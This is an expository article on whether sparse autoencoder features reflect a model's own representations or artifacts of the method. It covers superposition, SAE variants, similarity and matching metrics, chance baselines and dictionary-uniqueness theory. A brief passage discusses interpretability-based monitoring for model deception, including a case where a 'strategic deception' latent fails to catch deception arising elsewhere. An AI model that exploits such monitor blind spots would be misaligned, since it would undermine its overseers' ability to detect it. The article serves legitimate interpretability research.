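# Are the features found by sparse autoencoders properties of the model or artifacts of the method?

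## What dictionary features are and what is in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret a larger one, usually a language model. As the larger network processes a text, it produces a list of thousands of numbers at every word, and the SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few items from a very large set. Researchers usually call these items features, and people can often name them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and another that is active on discussions of brain science.

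Researchers disagree about whether these features belong to the model or are produced by the method. One view is that Claude 3 Sonnet already contained a Golden Gate Bridge feature and the sparse autoencoder uncovered it. Another is that the analysis created the feature, and that a different training procedure, random starting point or collection of texts would have divided the model's activations differently. The answer matters a good deal to anyone who wants to inspect a model for, say, a tendency to deceive.

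### Neurons, directions and superposition

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally. At a given layer, a language model has one vector of activations for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In some layers, each coordinate of the vector is the output of a neuron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The simplest common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

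Some neurons stand for one thing, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curves at one particular orientation. It also describes a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though cats and cars don't share a look that would explain this. The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make a network hard to follow because a link between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 links.

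The usual solution is to treat directions in activation space, rather than neurons, as the unit of analysis. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a feature may lie along any direction, not only a single neuron's axis. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions that combine by addition, so an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such a direction, from a strong version, that linear features are the best representation of all concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one.

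In parts of a language model, researchers have little choice but to look for directions instead of interpreting individual axes. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no operation that singles out its axes. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would give the same model with different coordinates.

Representing features as directions also leaves room for more features than neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these directions to represent more features than they have neurons. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features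 are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues thought they saw superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues then produced the effect in networks small enough to check, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They made up inputs x whose entries, the "features", are zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The training loss weights errors on more important features more heavily. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. As the features become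 rarer, it starts to store the others as well, in directions that are no longer all at right angles, but only if it has the ReLU.

So superposition can occur, but that it does occur in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In the example, a single neuron can only fire or stay silent, and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the network is right whenever A is present and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

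### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, the task of finding the directions is an old one, dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate way of doing it. For an activation vector x, the SAE's encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and its decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each entry f_i is the activation of one latent, and the vector d_i is that latent's decoder direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Its width, the number of latents, normally exceeds the number of dimensions in x: Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a great many activation vectors:

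$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets how strongly. It includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions in proportion.

The main designs differ in how they keep most latents at zero:

- ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty use the charge in the formula above, which silences weak latents but also shrinks the strong ones.
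- TopK SAEs, the design behind *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), have no such charge and keep only the k largest latents on each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set everything below it to zero, and pay for the number of active latents instead of their size.

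Suppose, for example, that the activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same vectors as its weights, with a bias of −0.2 on each latent, and the decoder has no bias. For the input x = (2.0, 0.5), the latents are 1.8, 0.3 and −1.8 before the ReLU and 1.8, 0.3 and 0 after it. The decoder returns (1.8, 0.3), which is off by 0.2 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.08. With λ = 0.2, the sparsity penalty is 0.2 × (1.8 + 0.3) = 0.42, and the total loss is 0.50.

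A TopK version with k = 1 would keep only the latent at 1.8 and return (1.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.29. A JumpReLU version with thresholds of 0.5 would do the same. Under BatchTopK with k = 1, the result depends on the other tokens in the batch. If there is one other token and its latents are all below 0.3, BatchTopK keeps both of our token's active latents and none of the other token's.

Suppose a second dictionary has a direction pointing along x, roughly (0.97, 0.24). One latent at strength 2.06 then reconstructs x almost perfectly, and the loss is about 0.41. The second dictionary is better for this vector but may be worse for thousands of others, and training favors a dictionary that does well on average over the sampled activations. The loss doesn't measure what the model later does with x. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this, and they use effects on the model's output as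 a separate check on the result.

Real dictionaries are much larger and still incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

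Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the units of the SAE "features", which tends to assume that they are properties of the model. A latent is a part of the SAE, and nobody doubts that it exists. A feature is the concept or variable that someone takes the latent to stand for. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a structure in the model's activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A latent can fall short of that in several ways. It may be too coarse or too fine. According to Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, one latent for "math" may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry as a dictionary grows, and it is unclear which of these the model had. A latent may also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained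 on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a latent for words that start with L, which can fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead.

### How the dispute arose

The question predates SAEs. In 2020 Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the third claim universality. Their evidence for it, which they described as anecdotal, was that four families of image models contained curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They also noted that such evidence could mislead, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector will respond to many of the same pictures even though they are different features. They wrote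 that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could create a kind of periodic table of visual features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few important models to study.

Two years later, Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive, and they thought the most promising route was to "identify and enumerate over all features" in it. They hoped to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to find a model with no deception features at all, because a model of the world has to represent unsavoury things. Paulo and Belrose observe that this kind of plan seems to presuppose a single objective decomposition into features. Bricken and colleagues had already asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient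 description after the fact. They did not choose between these views, though the similarity of features across models inclined them to think that features have some existence beyond any one model.

In 2024, people who worked on SAEs raised doubts themselves. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepted that many interpretable directions exist but argued that no catalogue of them, however long, would amount to an understanding of the model. For example, a model that represents coloured shapes using three colours and three forms has six basic units, but a wide enough SAE might list the nine combinations. In a later review of the essay, its author judged that "SAE realism" had been extremely widespread when it appeared and had since become much less common.

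*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a forum post from the same year, argues that the two may differ because an SAE solves a compression problem and a language model solves some other problem. Suppose that a developer trains a model on text without Wikipedia, and that someone then trains an SAE on the model's activations over text that includes it. The SAE may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax. The model never saw that syntax in training, so it is very unlikely to have a direction dedicated to it, and the feature would be a property of the SAE's training data rather than of the model.

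### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a feature is real tend to combine three questions. Does the feature reappear when someone repeats the analysis, for example with a new random seed or a wider dictionary? Does it occur in other models? Does the model use it in its computation? The answers can differ for the same feature.

An SAE can find the same feature on every training run even if the model doesn't use that feature. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents does best by assigning one to each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time, while separate latents for colour and shape would require two to be active. The pressure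 towards sparsity is the same on every run, so we should expect the same four latents each time, even though none of them is a variable in the model's computation.

The same essay gives the example of a network whose two inputs always lie on some complicated curve, but which treats them as independent. The curve will still show up in the network's activations, because it is in the data. By the same reasoning, it would show up in other networks with the same inputs, so a researcher could find it in many models even if none of them used it.

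Conversely, something a model computes with can be a property of that model even if other models lack it. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how language models from several families determine which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen family, a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) write a signal for the task. In the other families, the information emerges much earlier and is distributed over many components.

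A model may also use a feature that a given analysis misses, perhaps because the concept never came up in the SAE's training text. The 2024 forum post describes this omission as harmless, unlike a feature that is an artifact of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose report that many latents have no close counterpart when only the seed is changed, but the model may still use what those latents pick out.

For safety, the question about computation matters most, as a case in the forum post shows. An SAE trained on a model's play in strategy games yields a latent that looks like "strategic deception". The model actually relies on a broader variable, something like "power dynamics", and deception in these games happens to cluster along one direction. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that arises from the same variable in other settings, even if retraining the SAE reliably reproduced the latent.

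It is also the hardest question to test. The obvious experiment is to change the activations along a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that intervening on a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) can have the intended effect and still mislead us about how the model normally produces the behaviour.

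### Five views

The most confident view is that dictionaries recover the model's own features. Its supporters cite identifiability theorems, which state when the data permit only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose hold instead that a dictionary is one of many useful ways to divide up activation space. Sceptics suspect that the features owe much to the method and the data and may show little of what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent example of this scepticism. Others hold that subspaces of several dimensions belong to the model, but that the single directions an SAE picks out within them are arbitrary. Still others think that the model's own units are its neurons, and that the search for other units was a mistake or at least premature.

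## How to measure agreement between dictionaries and between networks

Testing whether features recur requires a definition of agreement between two dictionaries or two networks. Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. Two people's brains don't have matching neurons to compare, so neuroscientists usually present the same stimuli to both people and compare their brains' responses.

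Suppose we record the responses in two tables, X and Y. Each row is a stimulus, such as a picture or a token of text, and each column is a unit, such as a neuron or a latent. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not.

In a small example, network A has one unit for cats and one for cars. Its responses to pictures of a cat, a car, a cat in a car, and an empty street are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Network B's responses to the same pictures are (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71), (1.41, 0) and (0, 0), which are A's responses rotated by 45 degrees. B's first unit adds the cat and car signals and divides by √2, and its second subtracts the cat signal from the car signal and divides by √2.

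### Comparing responses to the same stimuli

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a way to compare two systems without pairing their units. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) breaks representational similarity analysis (RSA) into three steps. The researcher records each system's response pattern for each stimulus. For each system, they then compute the dissimilarity between every pair of patterns, for instance as the distance between them or one minus their correlation. The resulting table is called the representational dissimilarity matrix. Finally, they correlate the corresponding entries of the two systems' matrices.

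In our example, the cat and car pictures are 1.41 apart in both networks, and the cat picture and the cat-in-a-car picture are 1 apart in both. All the other distances agree too, so RSA gives a perfect score of 1. Reordering the units or rotating the whole space has no effect on distances, and doubling every response doubles all the distances and leaves their correlation unchanged. (With one minus correlation as the dissimilarity, this holds for rotation only approximately.)

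Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. After subtracting the mean of each column, they compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, apart from a constant factor. It also equals what we get by multiplying, entry by entry, the two networks' tables of dot products between stimuli and adding up the results. That makes CKA much like RSA with dot products in place of distances.

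CKA is 1 for our networks A and B. Rotation, reordering and overall scaling don't affect it, but stretching some units and not others does. If network C has the same two units as A, but its car unit's output is three times as large, the CKA of A and C is 0.78.

Hyperalignment, another method from neuroscience, aligns two systems using the Procrustes transformation, which is the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that minimizes ‖XR − Y‖. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the procedure for a group of people who watched the same nature documentary in a brain scanner. One person's responses serve as the reference, and the researchers rotate a second person's to fit them. They average the two, rotate a third person's responses to fit the average, and so on through the group. They then align everyone again to the resulting template and average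 once more. They fit the rotations on three quarters of the film and apply them to the remaining quarter, so a good fit there can't come from overfitting alone.

A rotation preserves all distances between patterns, so it can align two systems perfectly only if those distances already match. Differences in overall scale also worsen the fit, unless the researcher first normalizes the responses.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) ignores more kinds of difference between systems. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first reduce each system to the directions that explain, for example, 99 percent of the variance in its responses, since they regard many of the remaining directions as noise. They then find the linear combinations of X's directions and of Y's directions that correlate most strongly with each other, and average the correlations. Stretching a direction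 doesn't change the score, as long as the first step keeps the same subspace. The SVCCA score of A and C is therefore 1, although their CKA is 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues object to this freedom. They prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between full-rank sets of responses once there are at least as many units as stimuli, because some such transformation then turns any of these sets into any other. They also point out that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and that SVCCA-like scores do not distinguish networks that match in these from networks that match only in small ones.

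Linear regression is the simplest of the common methods. The researcher predicts each unit of system Y as a weighted sum of system X's units, fits the weights on some stimuli, and scores the predictions on others. Applying any invertible linear transformation to X's units doesn't change the score. The score is also asymmetric, because X may predict Y well even when Y predicts X badly.

Regression scores on brain data need a noise ceiling because a brain region responds somewhat differently each time a person sees the same picture, so even a perfect model cannot predict a recording exactly. Showing the picture repeatedly reveals how large this variation is. If two recordings of the same response correlate at 0.64, a noise-free prediction can correlate with either one at most √0.64 = 0.8. A model that reaches 0.6 is at three quarters of the ceiling.

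Measures that allow more freedom in matching networks are worse at telling them apart. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested on 35 vision models whether each measure gave higher scores to pairs with the same architecture and type of training than to other pairs. The gap between the two groups, divided by the spread within them, was about 3.9 for both RSA and CKA, 3.0 for Procrustes alignment, 2.1 for regression and 1.0 for SVCCA. RSA isn't necessarily better for every purpose, because if different architectures contain the same linearly readable information, a measure of that information should give them similar scores. Wu and colleagues leave this possibility open.

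### Matching individual units

Two sparse autoencoder dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model consist of directions in the same space, so we can compare them directly by computing the cosine of the angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Dictionaries from different models don't share a space, so researchers instead correlate the latents' activations on the same tokens.

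Once we have a similarity for every pair, we still have to decide which pairs to count. Suppose dictionary 1 has latents a and b, dictionary 2 has latents p and q, and the cosines are as follows.

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The maximum cosine similarity of a latent is its cosine with the best match in the other dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has latents a and b, and the other has p and q. Both a and b match p best, at 0.90 and 0.85, so the average is 0.875 and q goes unused. Requiring one-to-one matches prevents a and b from sharing p. A greedy procedure pairs the most similar latents first, a and p, which leaves b with q at 0.30 and lowers the average to 0.60. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It pairs a with q at 0.80 and b with p at 0.85, for an average of 0.825.

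*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses a stricter rule as its main measure, counting a pair only if each latent is the other's best match and their cosine is at least 0.7. In our example, only a and p meet this rule, so half of dictionary 1 is shared. All of it is shared if the rule only requires some match above 0.7. A report that "half the latents are shared" is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

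The similarity threshold also matters. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so latents that count as shared at that threshold may still differ a good deal.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) as a standard measure of whether training runs agree. For two dictionaries of n latents each, with directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ, it is

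$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where π runs over all one-to-one matchings. There are n! of these, far too many to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their directions.

The sign may matter when comparing latents. In most SAEs activations can't be negative, so latents with directions d and −d push the reconstruction in opposite directions and probably represent different things. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore keeps the sign when it compares SAE latents and drops it only for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary.

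The name "MCC" also causes confusion. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the correlation between matched latents' activations, and has a separate score for the cosine between their directions. The two scores can differ. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a low correlation between activations may mean either that the directions are wrong or that they are right and the encoder activates the wrong ones.

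Choi and colleagues tested a ReLU SAE on synthetic data with 3,072 known features in 768 dimensions. It recovered the feature directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. When they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search for the best activations for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975.

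Choi and colleagues also used synthetic data to test whether agreement between runs indicates correct features. Across many methods and settings, the cosine score between training runs had a correlation of 0.90 with the cosine score against the true dictionary. This is encouraging, but they built the data as sparse sums of independently chosen features, which is the assumption behind SAEs. The correlation is therefore little evidence about cases like the blue squares and red circles of the previous section, where every run can converge on the same wrong answer.

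Dictionaries of different widths are also hard to compare. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) consider two uncorrelated networks, X and Y, with three units each, and a third, Z, whose six units are copies of theirs. If each unit in the smaller network is matched to the most similar unit in the larger one, Z agrees perfectly with both X and Y, even though X and Y have nothing in common. Wide networks therefore look similar to everything. One-to-one matching doesn't solve this, because it leaves half of Z's units unmatched.

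Khosla and Williams's solution, soft matching, divides each unit's weight among several partners. Each unit of X has a total weight of 1/Nₓ, where Nₓ is the number of units in X, and the weights assigned to each unit of Z must sum to 1/N_z. The score is the highest weighted average correlation over all such divisions. Z now scores only 0.5 with each of X and Y. For networks of equal size, soft matching gives the same score as one-to-one matching.

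The table lists which changes to one of the two systems affect each score.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Scaling everything | Stretching some units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (with distances) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes score |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | No effect | Changes score |
| Procrustes alignment | No effect | No effect | No effect if normalized | Changes score |
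| SVCCA | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect if the same subspace is kept |
| Linear regression (explained variance) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect in the predicting system |
| One-to-one and soft matching | No effect | Changes score | No effect | No effect |

### Same geometry, different features

The rotation column is the important one for our question. Networks A and B get a perfect score from RSA, CKA, Procrustes alignment, SVCCA and regression, even though A has a cat unit and B does not. If we match the units one to one, each pair correlates at only 0.71. So two networks can score perfectly on those five measures even when no unit in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

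Khosla and Williams show the same thing with real weights. The first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 64 filters, many of which detect edges. After a random rotation of the layer, hardly any edge detectors remain. CKA and Procrustes alignment score the original and rotated layers as identical, but soft matching doesn't.

Whether a score's invariance to rotation is a defect depends on what one takes to be real. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, hold that brains share the geometry of their response patterns and that the tuning of individual locations is secondary. They note that the axes of their common space can be rotated freely. On this view, there is nothing further about individual units to measure. But the claim that an SAE has found a model's features is about particular directions, so no rotation-invariant score can test it.

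Khosla and Williams propose a test of whether the axes matter. They take two separately trained networks, gradually rotate one towards a random orientation, and compute the soft-matching score at each step. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not systematically change the score. In the image classifiers they tested, the score fell steadily. They suggest that nonlinear functions such as the ReLU are responsible, because these act on each neuron separately and so single out its axis.

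Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, combine the two kinds of measure to compare dictionaries from different language models. They pair each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlate with it most, then apply RSA and SVCCA to the decoder directions of the paired latents. A high score means that the features have similar relations to each other in both models. For example, two latents with similar directions in one model have partners with similar directions in the other. It doesn't mean that each pair stands for the same concept, and Lan and colleagues say their hypothesis could hold even if SAEs learn different features in different models. They also remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, or that have no top token in common. This raises the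 scores, which then describe the remaining pairs, not the whole dictionaries.

### Same features, low scores

Two networks may also get a low score even though they have exactly the same features, if they store those features in superposition.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks with the same n features and m neurons each, where m is less than n. For each stimulus, a vector z gives the strength of the features, and the neurons' responses are y = Az. The columns of A are the directions in which the network stores its features. The dot product between the responses to stimuli i and j is then

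$$y_i^\top y_j = z_i^\top A^\top A\, z_j = z_i^\top G\, z_j .$$

G = AᵀA is called the Gram matrix of the encoding. Its entry in row p and column q is the dot product of the directions for features p and q, so the entries off the diagonal record how much the features interfere. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. They prove that, for a large number of stimuli, RSA and linear CKA both come down to

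$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, if we treat each matrix as one long vector. The features z have dropped out. When both networks have the same features, the score depends only on how similarly they pack them.

To see how low it can go, suppose that each network stores 1,000 features in 100 neurons, and that we draw the entries of both encodings independently from a standard normal distribution. The numerator is then m²n on average, and Tr(G²) is mn(m + n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives an expected score of about

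$$\frac{m}{m+n+1} = \frac{100}{1101} \approx 0.09 .$$

The two networks share all their features but score only 0.09. Regression does no better, because the 100 neurons of one network span a tenth of the 1,000 dimensions of feature space and so predict about a tenth of the variance in the other.

Neither network is necessarily missing information. According to compressed sensing theory, sparse features can be recovered from a random encoding if the number of neurons exceeds roughly k ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. For 8 active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 neurons, though this estimate omits a constant factor that the theory does not specify.

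The score can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order, which Liu and colleagues call rank inversion. If two networks have 1,000 features each but share only some of them, the expected score is the shared fraction times the value from the formula above. A pair that shares 700 features and has 200 neurons per network scores 0.7 × 200/1201, or about 0.12. The pair that shares all its features scores only 0.09, because its features are more tightly packed. Liu and colleagues found such inversions in simulations where the networks shared between 70 and 100 percent of their features.

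The 0.09 figure depends on the two encodings being independent. Networks with similar architectures and training may well pack their features in similar ways, which would raise the score. Real features also occur together, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both points, but when they replaced the random encodings with learned ones, the score still fell as they compressed the features more.

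Matching neurons one by one has the same difficulty. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) imagine one network in which each neuron responds to a single feature and another in which a neuron mixes three features equally. The mixed neuron correlates with any of the three matching single-feature neurons at 1/√3 at most, or about 0.58. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), the best matches correlate at only 0.5.

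Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for mathematics, and a wider one has three latents of equal length, at right angles to each other, that add up to it. The cosine between the mathematics latent and each of the three is 0.58. This is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the mathematics latent is counted as having no counterpart, even though the wider dictionary can reproduce it exactly.

Longon et al. and Liu et al. both recommend using SAEs to compare networks by their features rather than their neurons. Longon et al. trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features. When the networks had 16 or 32 neurons, the SAE latents of a pair matched better than its neurons did. With eight neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features. Liu et al. also report gains on pretrained vision models, but they trained the two SAEs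 jointly to reconstruct each other's model, which favours agreement.

The recommendation is somewhat circular for our question because it assumes that SAE latents are the network's features, which is the point in dispute. Researchers can check the latents against the true features in toy networks, but not in large language models, where the true features are unknown.

### What chance alone produces

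A similarity score also needs a baseline. Suppose a latent's best match in another dictionary has a cosine of 0.3. To judge whether that is a partial match or a coincidence, we need to know how high the best cosine would be if the other dictionary were random.

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 768 dimensions of a small language model such as Pythia-160M, this is 0.036. But the best match is the largest of many cosines, and the largest of N is roughly

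$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} .$$

With 16,384 latents, the formula gives √(2 × 9.70/768) = 0.16, which is slightly too high. A more exact calculation gives 0.14, or 0.15 if we ignore the sign. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far above what chance would produce, and the probability that a single random pair reaches it is below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

One of the SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained scored barely above chance. It was a TopK SAE for synthetic data, with 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. Its features had an average cosine of 0.18 with the true directions, compared with about 0.14 for random directions, and its activations had almost no correlation with the true ones (0.02). It still explained 40 percent of the variance in the data.

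Scores expected by chance are much higher in low-dimensional spaces. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on 16 synthetic features in eight dimensions. Among 16 random directions in that space, the best match for a given feature has an absolute cosine of nearly 0.7 on average, and one-to-one matching lowers this only somewhat. The 0.63 they report for standard SAEs against the true features is therefore close to chance, but the 0.97 for TopK SAEs is clearly above it.

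These calculations assume that the directions are spread evenly over the space, but in real dictionaries they are not. If all of them lay within 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions would be above 0.5. The spread also depends on the type of SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds that in standard and TopK SAEs trained on vision models, most pairs of directions within a dictionary are nearly perpendicular, while MP-SAE dictionaries contain many pairs that are not. So 0.15 is in practice a lower limit, and researchers have to measure the actual floor for the dictionaries they are comparing.

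Researchers can estimate chance agreement in several ways. They can draw random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, or use an SAE with random weights, as Longon and colleagues do, or one trained on a randomized network. Lan and colleagues pair latents at random many times and check whether the real pairing scores higher than 95 percent of the random ones. This is a suitable test of whether the pairing matters, but a score based on best matches would beat random pairings too easily. If the real comparison selects each latent's best match from 16,384 candidates, the random comparison must do the same.

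The agreement between two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed also provides a useful ceiling. They will not agree perfectly, because training an SAE involves chance even though a language model's activations contain no measurement noise. If their PW-MCC is 0.5, a PW-MCC of 0.45 between dictionaries trained on different texts means changing the text made little difference.

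## The view that dictionaries recover the model's own features

On the realist view, a network's features exist before anyone trains an SAE on it, and a dictionary can get them right or wrong. The argument starts from the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, then finding the features means recovering those directions from the sums. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes this as lifting concepts out of superposition, and notes that compressed sensing, the usual theory for such problems, assumes the directions are already known. In a neural network, we have to estimate both the directions and their activations.

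Realists argue that sparsity makes it possible to recover the model's original directions. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same vector in infinitely many ways, and so can countless other dictionaries, but hardly any of these ways are sparse. Under the right conditions, only one dictionary can reconstruct all the activations using a few directions at a time, so an SAE that does this must have found the original directions.

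Dictionary learning has a good record outside machine learning. Olshausen and Field used sparse coding of natural images to explain what simple cells in the visual system respond to, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recounts. Hillar and Sommer give another example in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Neurons in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, but an electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many neurons, and neuroscientists had thought that this mixture carried little information about the rat's location. Dictionary learning split it into components that each respond to one place and together cover the rat's whole environment.

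### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most two features are active at once. The vector (2, 1) could then be twice the first direction plus the second, or the first plus the third. Even someone who knew the dictionary couldn't tell which features were active. The spark condition excludes such cases. A dictionary A satisfies it at sparsity k if

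$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

for all f and f′ with at most k nonzero entries. This is the case exactly when any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A space of m dimensions has at most m independent directions, so k can't exceed m/2. That is no obstacle in language models, whose activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and randomly drawn directions almost always satisfy the condition within this limit.

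Hillar and Sommer proved that the condition allows us to recover the dictionary from data alone. For n features, at most k of them active at a time, they construct a set of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

sparse activation patterns, where the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose k features out of n. Suppose a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition turns these patterns into data. Any other dictionary of n directions that rebuilds the data exactly, with at most k active per point, must then have the same directions, apart from their order and scaling.

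The idea of the proof is easiest to see for small k. If k = 1, every data point lies along a single feature's direction, so a rival dictionary needs a direction along each of the same lines. If k = 2, the points that combine "cat" and "car" fill a plane, as do those that combine "cat" and "dog". With enough points, the rival must have, for each plane, a pair of directions that spans it. The two planes meet only in the line for "cat", so the rival must have that direction too.

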